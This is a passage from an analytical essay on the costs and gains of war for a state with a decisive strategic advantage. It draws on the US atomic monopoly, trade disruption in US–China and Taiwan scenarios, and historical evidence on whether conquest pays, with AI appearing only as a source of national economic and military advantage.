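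Occupying the Soviet Union would have been a further burden, and American planners avoided it by limiting their aims. In November 1948 the government told the Joint Chiefs that they need not plan for unconditional surrender or for governing Soviet territory. The planners had assumed that the war would push the Soviet Union back to its 1939 borders and make it give up aggression. These aims would have left a hostile government in Moscow, with surviving scientists and a strong reason to build a bomb. Permanently preventing a Soviet bomb would have required inspectors with access to the whole country, which no Soviet leader was likely to grant unless an army occupied it.

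Bostrom was also counting the harm to the victims when he judged that such a war would have been almost unthinkably costly. About 28 million people lived in TROJAN's 70 target cities. *Superintelligent takeover* adds that the American public might not have supported an attack, and public support would have mattered a great deal in a war that began with mass killing and continued with years of conscription.

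### The case for attacking first

Preventive war nevertheless had many supporters among American military leaders, according to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*. They were often cryptic about it because it clashed with a strong national ideal of never striking first. General George Kenney, the first head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the atomic bombers, thought "preventive war" was the wrong name because he believed the country was already at war. His successor, Curtis LeMay, favored pre-emption, meaning a strike after an enemy had begun to attack but before the attack landed.

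Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and later campaigner against nuclear weapons, made the case from the opposite end of politics. He wanted a world government with a monopoly of force because he thought nuclear war would otherwise come sooner or later. For several years after 1945, he argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. He expected the threat to work but was sometimes willing to carry it out. In a letter of May 1948, he conceded that in a war the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe and do damage that no reconquest could undo, but he still thought the war would be worthwhile.

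In terms of Clausewitz's rule, Russell knew that the cost, *C*, would be enormous, but he accepted it because he thought *V*, the value of preventing all later nuclear wars, was even greater. His argument depended on his belief that peace between two nuclear powers could not last. If it could, the war would have achieved very little.

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory, was blunter. *Life* magazine reported after his death that he had said of bombing the Soviet Union, "why not today?" He too believed that war was coming anyway. In the notation of the last section, this amounts to setting *w*, the danger of waiting, close to 1, which makes almost any attack with a fair chance of success look better than delay. The mathematics gives no way to estimate *w*. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, which suggests that *w* was well below 1, though one lucky outcome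 cannot show that it was small.

In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examines how far such reasoning reached into government between 1949 and 1954. Many officials saw the American atomic lead as a wasting asset, one that loses value over time. Trachtenberg finds that senior officials took the idea of acting before the lead disappeared much more seriously than historians had assumed.

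He also finds that the government was more cautious just after the monopoly ended than it was a few years later. In 1950 and 1951 American leaders thought the United States was too weak to risk a general war, although the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs. By 1953 the country had rearmed, and the new administration was more willing to threaten escalation in Korea. Leaders became bolder because they were more confident that they could fight and win a war. During the monopoly they had been less confident of this than their sole possession of the bomb would suggest.

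### Why Truman and Eisenhower refused

In November 1948, Truman's government formally ruled out starting a war with the Soviet Union and chose to pursue its aims by methods short of war. Truman regarded the atomic bomb as a weapon that killed women and children, not an ordinary military weapon. In August 1950, his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the government disowned the speech. The following week, Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

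*NSC 68* also gave more practical reasons against a surprise attack. It said that the attack would probably not make the Soviet government capitulate, and that the Soviets could still go on to dominate most of Europe and Asia. It predicted that many Americans would find the attack repugnant, and that even a military victory would do little to settle the conflict between the two political systems. In terms of the rule, these were reasons to doubt that *p* was high, to expect a high *C*, and to put *V* lower than the advocates of war did.

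Eisenhower became president in 1953, with a far larger arsenal than Truman's. His advisers included preventive war among the options in Solarium, a broad review of national strategy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he dismissed that option by saying there were not enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets".

In June 1954 Eisenhower explained his main objection to a group of senior officers. He asked them to imagine being certain that they could destroy the main Soviet cities within a day. "Gain such a victory," he said, "and what do you do with it?" The winner would face a ruined and starving region without a government, stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. He was describing a DSA without an OSA. He set *p* at 1 for the sake of argument and still thought the war would be a disaster, largely because of its aftermath.

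Powell's model, which weighs the coming shift in power against the destruction of war, offers another way to read these decisions. *NSC 68* predicted a large shift, estimating that the Soviet Union might have 200 atomic bombs by 1954. It advised against attacking because the war was likely to be long and destructive, but also on moral grounds, which the model leaves out.

### What the monopoly won in diplomacy

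A state with a decisive strategic advantage should be able to get concessions without fighting. The United States tried to turn its monopoly into a permanent system of control with the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international agency would have taken charge of atomic energy, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto over penalties for countries that broke the rules. Bostrom treats the plan as a gentler route to a singleton.

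The Soviet Union refused. According to *Superintelligent takeover*, Stalin saw that the United States and its friends could easily outvote him on the Security Council. The United States also wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes, since whichever side moved first would have had to rely on the other's promise. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and could expect to have his own bomb before long.

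The monopoly did not prevent the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that June. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain in July, but not ones that could carry atomic bombs. The Western powers kept West Berlin mainly because they supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

The Soviet Union did not attack the transport planes, and some people credit the bomb for this. The historian David Holloway argues that the monopoly made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated. His account fits the record fairly well, and also fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear weapons are of little use for forcing another state to change its behaviour. The evidence is weaker on deterrence, because nobody can show that Stalin would have gone further in Berlin,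 or invaded Western Europe, if the United States had not had the bomb.

The monopoly's clearest benefit was probably that it reassured Western Europe. Countries there joined the United States in the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, although the war plans gave little hope of defending them on the ground. American atomic bombers made the promise of protection more believable than 17 divisions could.

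### Would a larger lead have been cheaper?

Bostrom's explanation for American restraint implies that better technology could have ended that restraint. If the United States had been able to disarm the Soviet Union instantly, the Red Army could not have marched to the Atlantic and millions of people need not have died. Several of the harms a war would have caused in 1949 did stem from the limits of the American arsenal. The bombs were too few to stop an army and too crude to use on anything much smaller than a city.

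However, a bigger lead does not necessarily let a country win with fewer deaths. By 1961 the United States had about 22,000 nuclear weapons, and the Joint Chiefs expected their full attack to kill about forty times as many Soviet citizens as the Harmon committee's highest estimate for 1949. Kaysen's small raid would have spared nearly all of them. The number of deaths depended on how precisely the United States could find and hit the important targets, and a bigger arsenal did not provide that precision.

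Better weapons would also have done little to resolve Eisenhower's question. A future state with superintelligence might disarm a rival without bloodshed and still have to inspect its laboratories or govern its people for decades. AI might make that easier too, but the 1949 case is no evidence either way, because the United States led only in destructive power.

The monopoly gives stronger evidence that governments misjudge such leads. Planners in 1946 assumed about twenty times as many bombs as existed. Intelligence officers estimating how far the Soviet army would advance in 1949 had to leave out the effect of the atomic offensive, because nobody had told them its timing or scale. BUSHWHACKER, a plan from early 1948, assumed that the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bomb in January 1952. Wolk (2000), in *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, recounts that when air samples confirmed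 the Soviet test of 1949, Louis Johnson preferred for a while to believe that a laboratory had blown up by accident.

Most of these mistakes were overestimates of the lead's size or duration. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) sees the same pattern throughout the Cold War. He endorses a 1950 description of security through technical superiority as "a most deadly illusion" and notes that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance. His argument applies less well to the kind of lead Bostrom imagines, which its holder could use to stop rivals from catching up. But a government would still have to know that it had such a lead, and American leaders could not agree on what theirs would achieve.

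General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, was "absolutely certain" that his crews could put the bomb wherever the country wanted it. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, replied that this rested on unconfirmed assumptions about Soviet defences, and in March 1949 the Joint Chiefs' own intelligence committee largely agreed with him. The Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, and this rivalry was useful because it gave Denfeld a reason to check the Air Force's claims. The leaders of a secret AI project might have no such rival inside their own government.

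## Lost trade and economic disruption

A state that nobody can bomb or invade can still lose a great deal of income by going to war, even if it wins every battle. If an American attack in 1949 had led the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe, American companies would have lost many of their best customers until somebody retook the region.

Delaney's list of costs includes lost trade and diverted resources. Unlike the risk of retaliation, these do not depend on whether any enemy weapons survive. Many states have won wars far from home, so there is some historical evidence of how large these costs are. The costs of a war between the two largest economies, or of one fought during an AI-driven boom, can only be estimated with models and arithmetic.

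### How a distant war costs money

When a country stops trading with an enemy, its loss depends more on how easily it can find another supplier than on how much the two traded. If it buys $100 billion of goods a year from the enemy and could buy the same goods elsewhere for $110 billion, it loses $10 billion a year. If nobody else makes the goods, it can lose far more than $100 billion, because one missing part can stop a factory from finishing a much more expensive product, such as a $30,000 car that needs a $5 chip.

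Trade with neutral countries can fall too. Some relied on parts from the enemy, and others compete for the same substitutes, which raises prices. A country with many trading partners can switch between them, so a war with one of them harms its economy less than it would if the country depended on its enemy for a few essential goods.

Wars near shipping routes also raise the price of insurance and energy. If insurers raise their charge for a voyage from 0.2 to 1 per cent of a tanker's value, the voyage costs $800,000 more for a $100 million tanker, which is only 40 cents a barrel if it carries 2 million barrels. The serious damage comes when shipowners refuse to sail, because the oil does not arrive and its price rises everywhere, including in countries that pump their own. In a country that produces as much oil as it uses, oil companies gain roughly what drivers and factories lose, but the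 government may hear more from drivers than from oil companies.

War also takes people and machines away from other work. Gross domestic product (GDP) can hide this because it counts both missiles and houses as output. GDP can therefore rise during a war while people have less to live on.

### Whether trade survives

Scholars disagree about how much trade a war stops. In *Sleeping with the Enemy*, Levy and Barbieri (1999) noted that liberal theorists, who tend to think trade encourages peace, and realists, who emphasise power, mostly agree that trade ends or falls sharply once a war begins. Levy and Barbieri challenged this assumption, arguing that war and trade had no apparent systematic relationship. When Anderton and Carter concluded that war significantly reduces trade, Barbieri and Levy (2001) replied that the evidence was not strong enough to show this, or to show that the prospect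 of losing trade deters leaders from fighting.

*Collateral Damage* (2010), by the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor, found that wars caused large losses of trade that persisted after the fighting stopped, and that neutral countries lost trade as well. Glick and Taylor used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. With records going back to 1870 for almost every country that had them, they estimated how far trade differed from the prediction during a war and in the years after it. They calculated that trade lost because of the two world wars may have cost at least as much as the losses historians usually count, such as the deaths of workers.

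The findings may disagree partly because they come from different kinds of war. A naval blockade in a world war stops far more trade than a short war over a border. Timing also affects the results. If merchants expect a war and find other customers in advance, trade falls before the war starts, and a comparison with the last year of peace understates the loss. Glick and Taylor's method is less affected by this problem, and their result is the better guide to a long war between major powers.

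Neither side of this debate measured winners and losers separately. A fall in trade between two countries reduces both countries' trade by the same dollar amount, which hurts the smaller economy more. A loss of $100 billion is 5 per cent of a $2 trillion economy and about 0.3 per cent of a $30 trillion one. If Glick and Taylor are right that the losses persist, the winner does not regain its trade at once, since its old customers may have become poor or found other suppliers.

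Barbieri and Levy's point about deterrence could hold even if they were wrong about trade, because leaders who expect a short war may give little thought to their exporters.

### Winners that fight abroad

The most useful evidence on winners comes from *The Price of War* by Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026). They collected economic data on 60 countries from 1870 to 2023 and recorded where the fighting took place, finding nearly 700 cases in which a war began on a country's soil. They could then distinguish "war sites", where the fighting took place, from belligerents that fought only abroad and third countries that stayed out. In the Gulf War, for instance, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Israel were war sites, and the United States was a belligerent.

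For each group, they measured how far the economy moved from its prewar trend over the eight years after a war began. They scaled the results to a war whose casualties equal 2 per cent of the war site's population. In such a war, output at the war site falls by nearly 10 per cent within about four years, and prices end up about 20 per cent higher. A full recovery takes around twelve years, although the average war lasts three. (Readers may come across a much larger figure in an earlier draft, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2024), which put the fall in output at roughly 30 per cent.)

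Belligerents that fought abroad did far better than countries where the war took place. On average, their output stayed on its prewar trend, and their stock markets held up better than those of war sites or third countries. In wars between states, Federle and colleagues found that losers did worse than winners, both among countries with fighting on their own soil and among those that fought only abroad. Winners with fighting on their own soil still had lower output and higher prices, but winners that fought only abroad largely avoided these effects.

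A state with a DSA could expect to be in that last group. Federle and colleagues also found that countries that start wars are much less likely than others to become war sites. On this evidence, the typical distant victory has cost the winner little, at least as measured by GDP, and the costs Delaney lists look modest.

However, GDP understates the burden. Military spending in belligerent countries rose by as much as 2.5 per cent of GDP, just as it did at war sites, and the armed forces grew by nearly 1 per cent of the population. If output stays the same, spending an extra 2.5 per cent of it on the military leaves that much less for everything else. Federle and colleagues think this spending probably explains why output held up, by creating work that offset the damage from lost trade. They acknowledge that people's welfare can fall while output rises.

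The average also hides the effect of trading with the country where the fighting takes place. A third country whose imports from the war site were worth 3 per cent of its GDP saw its output fall by 2 per cent, while one with no such trade and no common border was hardly affected. For comparison, Germany's imports from France were worth about 2 per cent of German GDP in 2023. Exposure through trade mattered for belligerents as well. A power that fights a major supplier should therefore expect noticeable economic effects, while one that defeats a poor and isolated country may see hardly any.

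Economic trouble can also cause wars, which would make wars look more damaging than they are. Federle and colleagues therefore read the history of each war between states and dropped six in which short-term economic problems seemed to have played a critical part. One was the Falklands War of 1982, which Argentina's military government began after failing to carry out economic reforms. Excluding these wars barely changed the results. In the remaining wars, growth and inflation beforehand did not help predict which countries would become war sites.

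A more serious problem is that governments choose their distant wars. They presumably avoid many that they expect to be ruinous, so the wars in the data probably cost less than the ones they declined to fight would have. The 117 observations of output for winners that fought abroad also come from fewer separate cases, because one coalition can supply many observations. In the Gulf War, for example, the United States and ten other countries all count as belligerents.

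The method is also a poor fit for a naval war in the Pacific. Federle and colleagues wanted to identify places where fighting did material damage to a country's core territory, so they left out battles at sea and on remote islands. A war between the United States and China might consist largely of such battles and do its worst economic damage through trade.

### Estimates for a war between the United States and China

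In *War with China*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola considered non-nuclear wars between the United States and China that were brief or long and mild or severe. They expected both economies to suffer, but China's far more, because much of the Western Pacific would become a war zone. China would lose a large part of its trade with the region and the rest of the world, and the loss of energy supplies that arrive by sea would be especially damaging.

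Watching America's *If US and China Go to War, Don't Underestimate the Pain* puts the study's estimated GDP losses at 5 to 10 per cent for the United States and 25 to 35 per cent for China. The shipping news site gCaptain reports the same range for the United States after a year of war but a Chinese loss of up to 25 per cent. In both accounts, the United States loses much less than China but still has a recession on the scale of a severe financial crisis.

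In RAND's *War with China*, Gompert and his co-authors describe a United States that is fairly confident of winning an intense war but might keep it limited and accept something short of victory because the costs would be so severe. China might make the opposite choice in a war over Taiwan, enduring a long and intense conflict because it considered defeat even worse. At first, most of the losses would be ships, aircraft and other military equipment. Economic costs would grow as the war went on, and a government that expected a quick victory could easily leave them out of its calculations.

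Newer estimates give more weight to computer chips. In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics modelled a war over Taiwan in which trade between the United States and China collapses and shipping through the Taiwan Strait stops. Strategic Analysis' *What a Taiwan war would mean* reports a total loss of $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 per cent of world GDP. The model's estimates for the United States and China are first-year losses, according to Insurance Journal (2026). South Korea's economy could shrink by 23 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*.

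| Loss of GDP | RAND, 2016 | Bloomberg Economics, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5–10% | 6.6% |
| China | 25–35% | 11% |
| Taiwan | | 40% |
| South Korea | | 23% |
| World | | 9.6% |

The two sets of estimates are fairly close for the United States but not for China. At the midpoints of the RAND study's ranges, China loses four times as large a share of its economy as the United States does. In Bloomberg's model, China loses less than twice as large a share. This gap is a reason not to rely on either figure, or to assume that an economic war would hurt the weaker side so badly that the stronger side's losses would not matter.

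Bloomberg estimates that the United States would lose about $2 trillion in the first year of the war, in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. By Clausewitz's rule, its gains from the war would have to be worth more than that, even before counting the dead, the lost ships and the losses of the second year.

Much of the damage would come from losing Taiwan's chips. According to the research firm Rhodium Group, the island makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, and companies that depend on Taiwanese chips could lose as much as $1.6 trillion in revenue a year. In Bloomberg's scenario, Apple's iPhone sales fall by 90 per cent. Even a Chinese blockade without a wider war would reduce world GDP by 5 per cent, according to a Bloomberg forecast in Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026).

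The size of the losses would depend heavily on how well manufacturers could cope with a chip shortage. The Columbian explains that an earlier version of Bloomberg's model, from 2024, assumed that output of everything containing chips would fall in line with chip supply. In that model, production of smartphones and similar devices fell by 60 per cent in a blockade and by 85 per cent in a war, which would also cut off much of South Korea's production. The losses would be smaller if companies could draw on stocks, redesign their products or buy from other factories. Companies that need the most advanced chips would probably have few such options, since Chatham House expects alternative sources of supply to take decades to build.

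An American victory would not necessarily end the shortage, because the fighting could wreck Taiwan's chip factories. Those factories also make the chips used in AI data centres, so a war to protect an American lead in AI could cut off the hardware that lead depends on. The United States would keep its installed chips and China would face shortages too, so the lead might survive while AI progress slowed in both countries.

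Trade might also take a long time to recover. Taipei Times (2026) describes a report on what would happen if China attacked Taiwan and failed. Exports make up 20 per cent of China's GDP and 10 per cent of America's, so China would have more to lose from a break in trade. According to the report, though, the humiliation would leave Beijing "strongly tempted to relaunch the war". Companies that believed this would be slow to reopen factories in China or sign long contracts there, so the winner would keep losing trade after the war ended.

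### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven, an American targeting system that uses AI, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a pace few militaries in history could have matched.

The war nevertheless coincided with disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally travels. Iran lies along the northern shore, and a country in that position can hurt a stronger enemy without defeating its navy, because a few mines, missiles or drones may be enough to keep shipowners away. The attacker has to make the passage safe enough for commercial companies to risk their ships and crews, which is much harder than destroying a list of targets.

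A count of targets hit therefore does not measure progress towards a war's political aims or its economic cost. Much of that cost falls on Asian importers that took no part in the decision to attack, because most of the oil that leaves the Gulf goes to Asia. Their losses matter for an OSA only if they also hurt the attacker, for example by making its imports more expensive or angering its allies.

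Chatham House thinks a Taiwan crisis would do far more damage to the world economy than the oil disruption in the strait. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than oil, which comes from many countries, is held in government reserves, and is usually interchangeable from one barrel to the next. How much a war's winner loses depends heavily on which goods the war interrupts, and that is hard to predict from the balance of military power.

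### The cost of delaying rapid growth

Delaney's other economic cost is the growth that a country gives up when it diverts resources to a confrontation. If output multiplies by a factor *G* every year, a complete halt of *t* years leaves it lower than it would otherwise have been by a share of

1 − *G*⁻ᵗ.

If an economy grows by 3 per cent a year, *G* is 1.03, and a six-month halt leaves output about 1.5 per cent lower than it would have been. If the economy doubles every year, *G* is 2, and the same halt leaves output about 29 per cent lower. That 29 per cent loss is nearly three times what Federle and colleagues found in the average country with a war on its own soil.

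A war may slow growth without stopping it if the military takes only some of the computers, factories and electricity driving the expansion. The last column of the table shows the effect of growth that is a tenth slower than normal for six months.

| Annual growth | Loss of output if growth stops for six months | Loss of output if growth slows by a tenth for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
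| 30% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 29% | 3.4% |

The size of Delaney's cost therefore depends on how much of the economy a confrontation would absorb. A short operation with existing weapons might hardly reduce growth. A crash programme of missile defences and sensors could reduce it a lot, though some of that work might also improve civilian technology. Federle and colleagues found a slight rise in productivity in countries that fought abroad, but it was not statistically significant.

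The loss would also be hard to see. Suppose an economy has an output of 100 when a war begins and would have reached 200 a year later. If the war halts growth for six months, output reaches only 141 by then. The country has lost 29 per cent of what it could have had, but it is 41 per cent richer than when the war began, so few voters would think it had lost much. Leaders who judge a war by whether living standards fall would probably ignore the loss.

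The loss may matter less than the percentages suggest. It is a large share of output because the economy is growing fast, and that growth also lets the country recover quickly. The country still reaches every level of wealth it would have reached without the war, but six months later. If growth eventually levels off, the gap in output disappears. And if extra wealth matters less to people the more they have, waiting half a year for enormous riches may be a small sacrifice.

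This argument is weaker if other countries keep growing. A neutral country that had been growing just as fast would keep growing during the war, and its output would rise by 41 per cent relative to the belligerent's. A state that beat its main rival could therefore lose ground to a third power, a serious loss for a government that fought to stay ahead.

Rapid growth can also be a reason to put off a war. If one country's economy doubles in a year while its rival's grows by 3 per cent, the ratio of the first economy to the second rises by a factor of 1.94. The faster-growing country's chance of winning will probably improve in the meantime, and it may get what it wants through economic dominance without fighting. But a leader that expects its rival to catch up next year may be willing to give up six months of growth to keep its advantage.

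### Whether a power with abundant AI labour would need trade

Someone who expects AI to do almost all work might answer that the leader would have little trade to lose. Countries import many goods because foreigners can make them more cheaply. If AI systems and robots could make nearly everything at home at very low cost, cutting off trade with a rival would hardly matter, and evidence from past wars would be a poor guide to the future.

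A leader that is better at making everything can still gain from trade. Suppose an hour of the leader's machine time can produce either 20 drones or 10 tonnes of refined metal, while an hour of the rival's can produce 1 drone or 2 tonnes. For each tonne of metal it produces, the leader gives up making 2 drones, while the rival gives up only half a drone. If the leader trades one drone for each tonne of the rival's metal, the leader ends up one drone better off per tonne and the rival half a drone better off. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it applies to a country full of robots as long as its machines, energy and land have more than one use.

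The gain from trade could still be tiny. If the rival can sell 1,000 tonnes a year, trade saves the leader 1,000 drones a year. If the leader's machines work a million hours a year, they could make 20 million drones, so trade adds only 0.005 per cent. The objection is right that a leader whose economy was vastly larger than everyone else's would lose very little by giving up this kind of trade.

This argument is weaker for goods that labour alone cannot produce. AI workers cannot create mineral deposits. They could find substitutes, recycle scrap or extract minerals from poorer ore, and cheap labour would make all of these easier, but each would take time, energy and equipment. In the meantime, an import worth very little as a share of GDP can be essential, just as a car cannot be finished without its chips.

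Timing is the greater problem for the objection. When a state first had abundant AI labour, its data centres would still run on chips from the existing supply chain, which runs through Taiwan. Building chip factories and their supplier industries at home would require more than intelligent software. If the state had to act quickly because its lead was temporary, it would still depend on others when it acted. A state that could wait until it made everything at home would lose far less by fighting, but it would also have less need to hurry.

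The objection also concerns only one of the two economic costs that Delaney describes. Robots cannot build data centres while they are building missiles, so even a self-sufficient economy would give up growth to fight. If AI labour made that economy double every year, it would reduce the need for trade but also increase the growth lost to any delay.

A leader that lacked a mineral could instead try to take the mines by force. The price of its supply would then depend on the cost of holding them.

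## What a victor gains from conquest and pays to keep it

A country that seizes foreign mines collects something from them each year and pays something each year to hold them. The same goes for factories and for whole countries. Let *Y* be a territory's yearly output before the war. Let *f* be the fraction of it that disappears because of the war and the occupation, and *s* the share of the rest that the victor takes. *K* is the yearly cost of control, and *L* is the yearly damage that the seizure does to the victor's own economy. The victor's net gain each year is then

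*s*(1 − *f*)*Y* − *K* − *L*.

If *Y* is 100 and the occupation destroys 30 per cent of it, 70 remains. A victor that takes 30 per cent of that collects 21. If control costs 5 and damage at home costs 1, the victor gains 15 a year. A war that cost 300 to win would then take twenty years to pay for itself.

### Angell's case against conquest

Writers have argued for more than a century about whether conquest pays. Norman Angell (1909), in *The Great Illusion*, concentrated on *s* and *L*. Angell, an English-born journalist, was writing during the naval race between Britain and Germany, when many people assumed that the winner of a war would take the loser's trade and colonies. He expanded his original pamphlet into a book in 1910. His argument runs as follows:

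1. An invader cannot destroy a country's trade without destroying its people, who are also the invader's potential customers.
2. Modern wealth depends on credit, and credit crosses borders. If an invader confiscated shares, ships or mines, the financial damage at home would exceed the value of the property.
3. The invader therefore has to leave property with its owners, in which case its own citizens get nothing.
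4. For similar reasons, nobody can profitably collect tribute, and a large indemnity costs the collector so much that it is a bad bargain.
5. Annexation does not remove competitors. If Germany conquered Holland, German merchants would still face Dutch ones, who would now be inside the German customs border.

A victor that confiscates property therefore suffers an *L* larger than its takings, and a victor that respects property has an *s* of zero.

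Angell's main example was Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany took from France in 1871. A critic in the *Daily Mail* had valued it at $330 million. Angell replied that it paid the German treasury about $5.6 million a year, at the same rate per head as Prussia, and that Germany spent more than that on it. He also pointed out that Belgian 3 per cent bonds sold at 96 and German ones at 82, so investors accepted a return of about 3.1 per cent from weak Belgium but wanted about 3.7 per cent from powerful Germany. The prices show that investors were not worried about Belgian property, but they may have been wrong, since Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 and its army later dismantled Belgian factories and shipped the machines home.

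In his 1913 preface, Angell called war futile even for the winner and denied thinking it had become impossible, the view people often remember him for. He also didn't think small countries were politically safe. He claimed that Holland's wealth would survive a serious threat from Germany, but doubted that the country could keep its independence.

Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, thought Angell had claimed more than he needed to. Jones argued that conquest could bring some economic gain, but that the expected gain was worth considerably less than the cost of the war, a weaker claim that has held up better.

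### What Germany took from France

The payments Germany took from France after defeating it in June 1940 were a hard test of Angell's claim about tribute. The armistice required France to pay for the German army of occupation, and Germany set the charge at 20 million marks a day, far more than the army cost. Germany also imposed an exchange rate of 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark and brought the bill to 400 million francs a day. The Germans could spend these francs on French goods.

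*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) uses a model of economic growth to estimate that France's payments to Germany required it to consume 16 per cent less for twenty years. Germany's conscription of French workers and controls on wages and prices added substantially to the loss. After the liberation, inflation shrank the wartime government's debt and foreign credit eased the burden, so the French did not actually go through twenty years of reduced consumption.

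In *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), the same economists describe the payments as one of the largest transfers ever between countries and a significant help to the German war effort. Wilson Quarterly (2008) compares them with the reparations Germany paid between 1923 and 1931, which came to 83 per cent of one year's output. France paid much more, and much faster. Occhino and colleagues think this was probably the most a victor can extract from a state it leaves intact.

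These figures are strong evidence against Angell's fourth step. But they measure France's losses, and Germany's profit also depended on the cost of the occupation. Germany kept that cost down by leaving a French government at Vichy to collect taxes and run the police.

Angell was asking whether conquest makes citizens richer, and he might have replied that ordinary Germans were no better off by 1945. But a government may care more about its power than about its citizens' wealth. If it can turn French output into German weapons, conquest serves its purposes even when no German household gains.

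### When conquest pays

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman generalised from cases like this one, arguing that ruthless invaders can exploit modern industrial societies profitably. He was replying to the common view that nationalism makes every occupation unprofitable, because strikes and sabotage reduce output while policing costs rise sharply.

He examined five occupations:

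- Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany, 1914–18
- the Ruhr and Rhineland under France and its allies, 1923–24
- the Japanese empire, 1910–45
- Western Europe under the Nazis, 1940–44
- Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union, 1945–89

Conquerors gained little from occupying Belgium and from the early months of the Ruhr occupation, which Liberman blamed on the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness. He found that elsewhere repression kept resistance low and people went to work. He argued that economic development helps the conqueror because a richer country has more to take, and because people who do not grow their own food depend on wages, so an occupier can force them to choose between working and starving.

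Liberman deliberately left out the cost of the war, foreign sanctions and the reactions of other states, and he accepted that conquest usually does not pay once those are counted. His book is therefore about the yearly gain, and is compatible with Jones's view that the war costs more than the winnings. In his review, *Vassals can be good for you*, Danchev asked whether conquest was paying in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. That is a fair challenge to a careless reader, but Liberman made his claim only about industrial societies.

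Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, raised a more damaging objection. An occupier can try to extract wealth only from countries it has conquered, and a population that fights hard against invasion will probably also fight hard against occupation. France fell in six weeks and then gave the Germans relatively little trouble, but Germany never conquered Britain, so nobody knows how profitable occupying it would have been.

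Brooks also thought that Liberman had misjudged the Soviet case. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but later it subsidised its allies. A RAND study estimated that the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet output in 1980, with 64 per cent of that, or about 1.9 per cent of output, going to Eastern Europe. In 1988 an estimate that the subsidies to Eastern Europe came to $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier. Suppressing resistance does not by itself make an economy worth having, since the region needed these subsidies even though Soviet troops and secret police kept it quiet for most of four decades.

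### Why advanced economies are harder to exploit

Brooks also argued that the gains from conquering a rich country have fallen even if nobody there resists, which means that *f* in the formula has risen.

This is partly because more wealth now depends on what people know. An invader can ship machines home, but specialised ones are much less useful without the staff who understand them, and the most skilled people often find it easiest to flee. New products need investors willing to take risks, and investors avoid places where a foreign army could seize their profits. Knowledge work is also harder to supervise. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but not whether an engineer at a screen is solving a problem or quietly refusing to.

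Production has also spread across borders. An invader that captures a country with a gearbox factory may still need engines from a second country and body panels from a third. It can make the missing parts, convert other factories or buy from abroad, and each option costs money. It could sell the gearboxes instead, but customers will look for a safer supplier.

Brooks presented these as deductive arguments, none decisive alone, and acknowledged that there were hardly any cases to test them on. No country has conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945.

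The chip industry is a good test of this logic. Taiwan's most advanced chip plants use lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and these contain German mirrors and American light sources. The plants also need Japanese chemicals, American design software and a steady supply of spare parts. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. He had an obvious interest in discouraging an invasion, but his description of the supply chain was accurate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines remotely.

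If the suppliers stopped cooperating, output might fall by 95 per cent, from 100 to 5. On the earlier figures, a victor taking 30 per cent of what remained would collect 1.5 a year and spend 5 on control. Brooks's argument therefore applies very well to an invader whose conquest turns the Netherlands, Japan and the United States against it.

This argument is weaker in other cases. An invader that had the suppliers on its side, or could frighten them into cooperating, would keep much more of the output. It might also attack to deprive its rival of chips, and ruining the factory would achieve that. And the argument hardly applies to oil, which foreign contractors can pump without the population's help.

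This leaves the question of why powerful countries no longer conquer weak, oil-rich ones. *Crude Calculations* (2021) focuses on the would-be conqueror's economy. High productivity has opposing effects on the profits of conquest, and one is that it raises the opportunity cost. A soldier guarding a pipeline could be doing other work, which is worth more in a rich country. If a worker produces $150,000 a year at home, 100,000 soldiers cost $15 billion a year in lost output, not counting their equipment. In a country where a worker produces $5,000, the same army costs $500 million a year.

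### Iraq after the victory

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that a victor can lose far more troops holding a country than conquering it. American troops crossed the border on 20 March and took Baghdad on 9 April. About 140 American service members had died by 1 May, when President Bush declared an end to major combat. The total had risen to nearly 4,500 by the time American troops left in December 2011.

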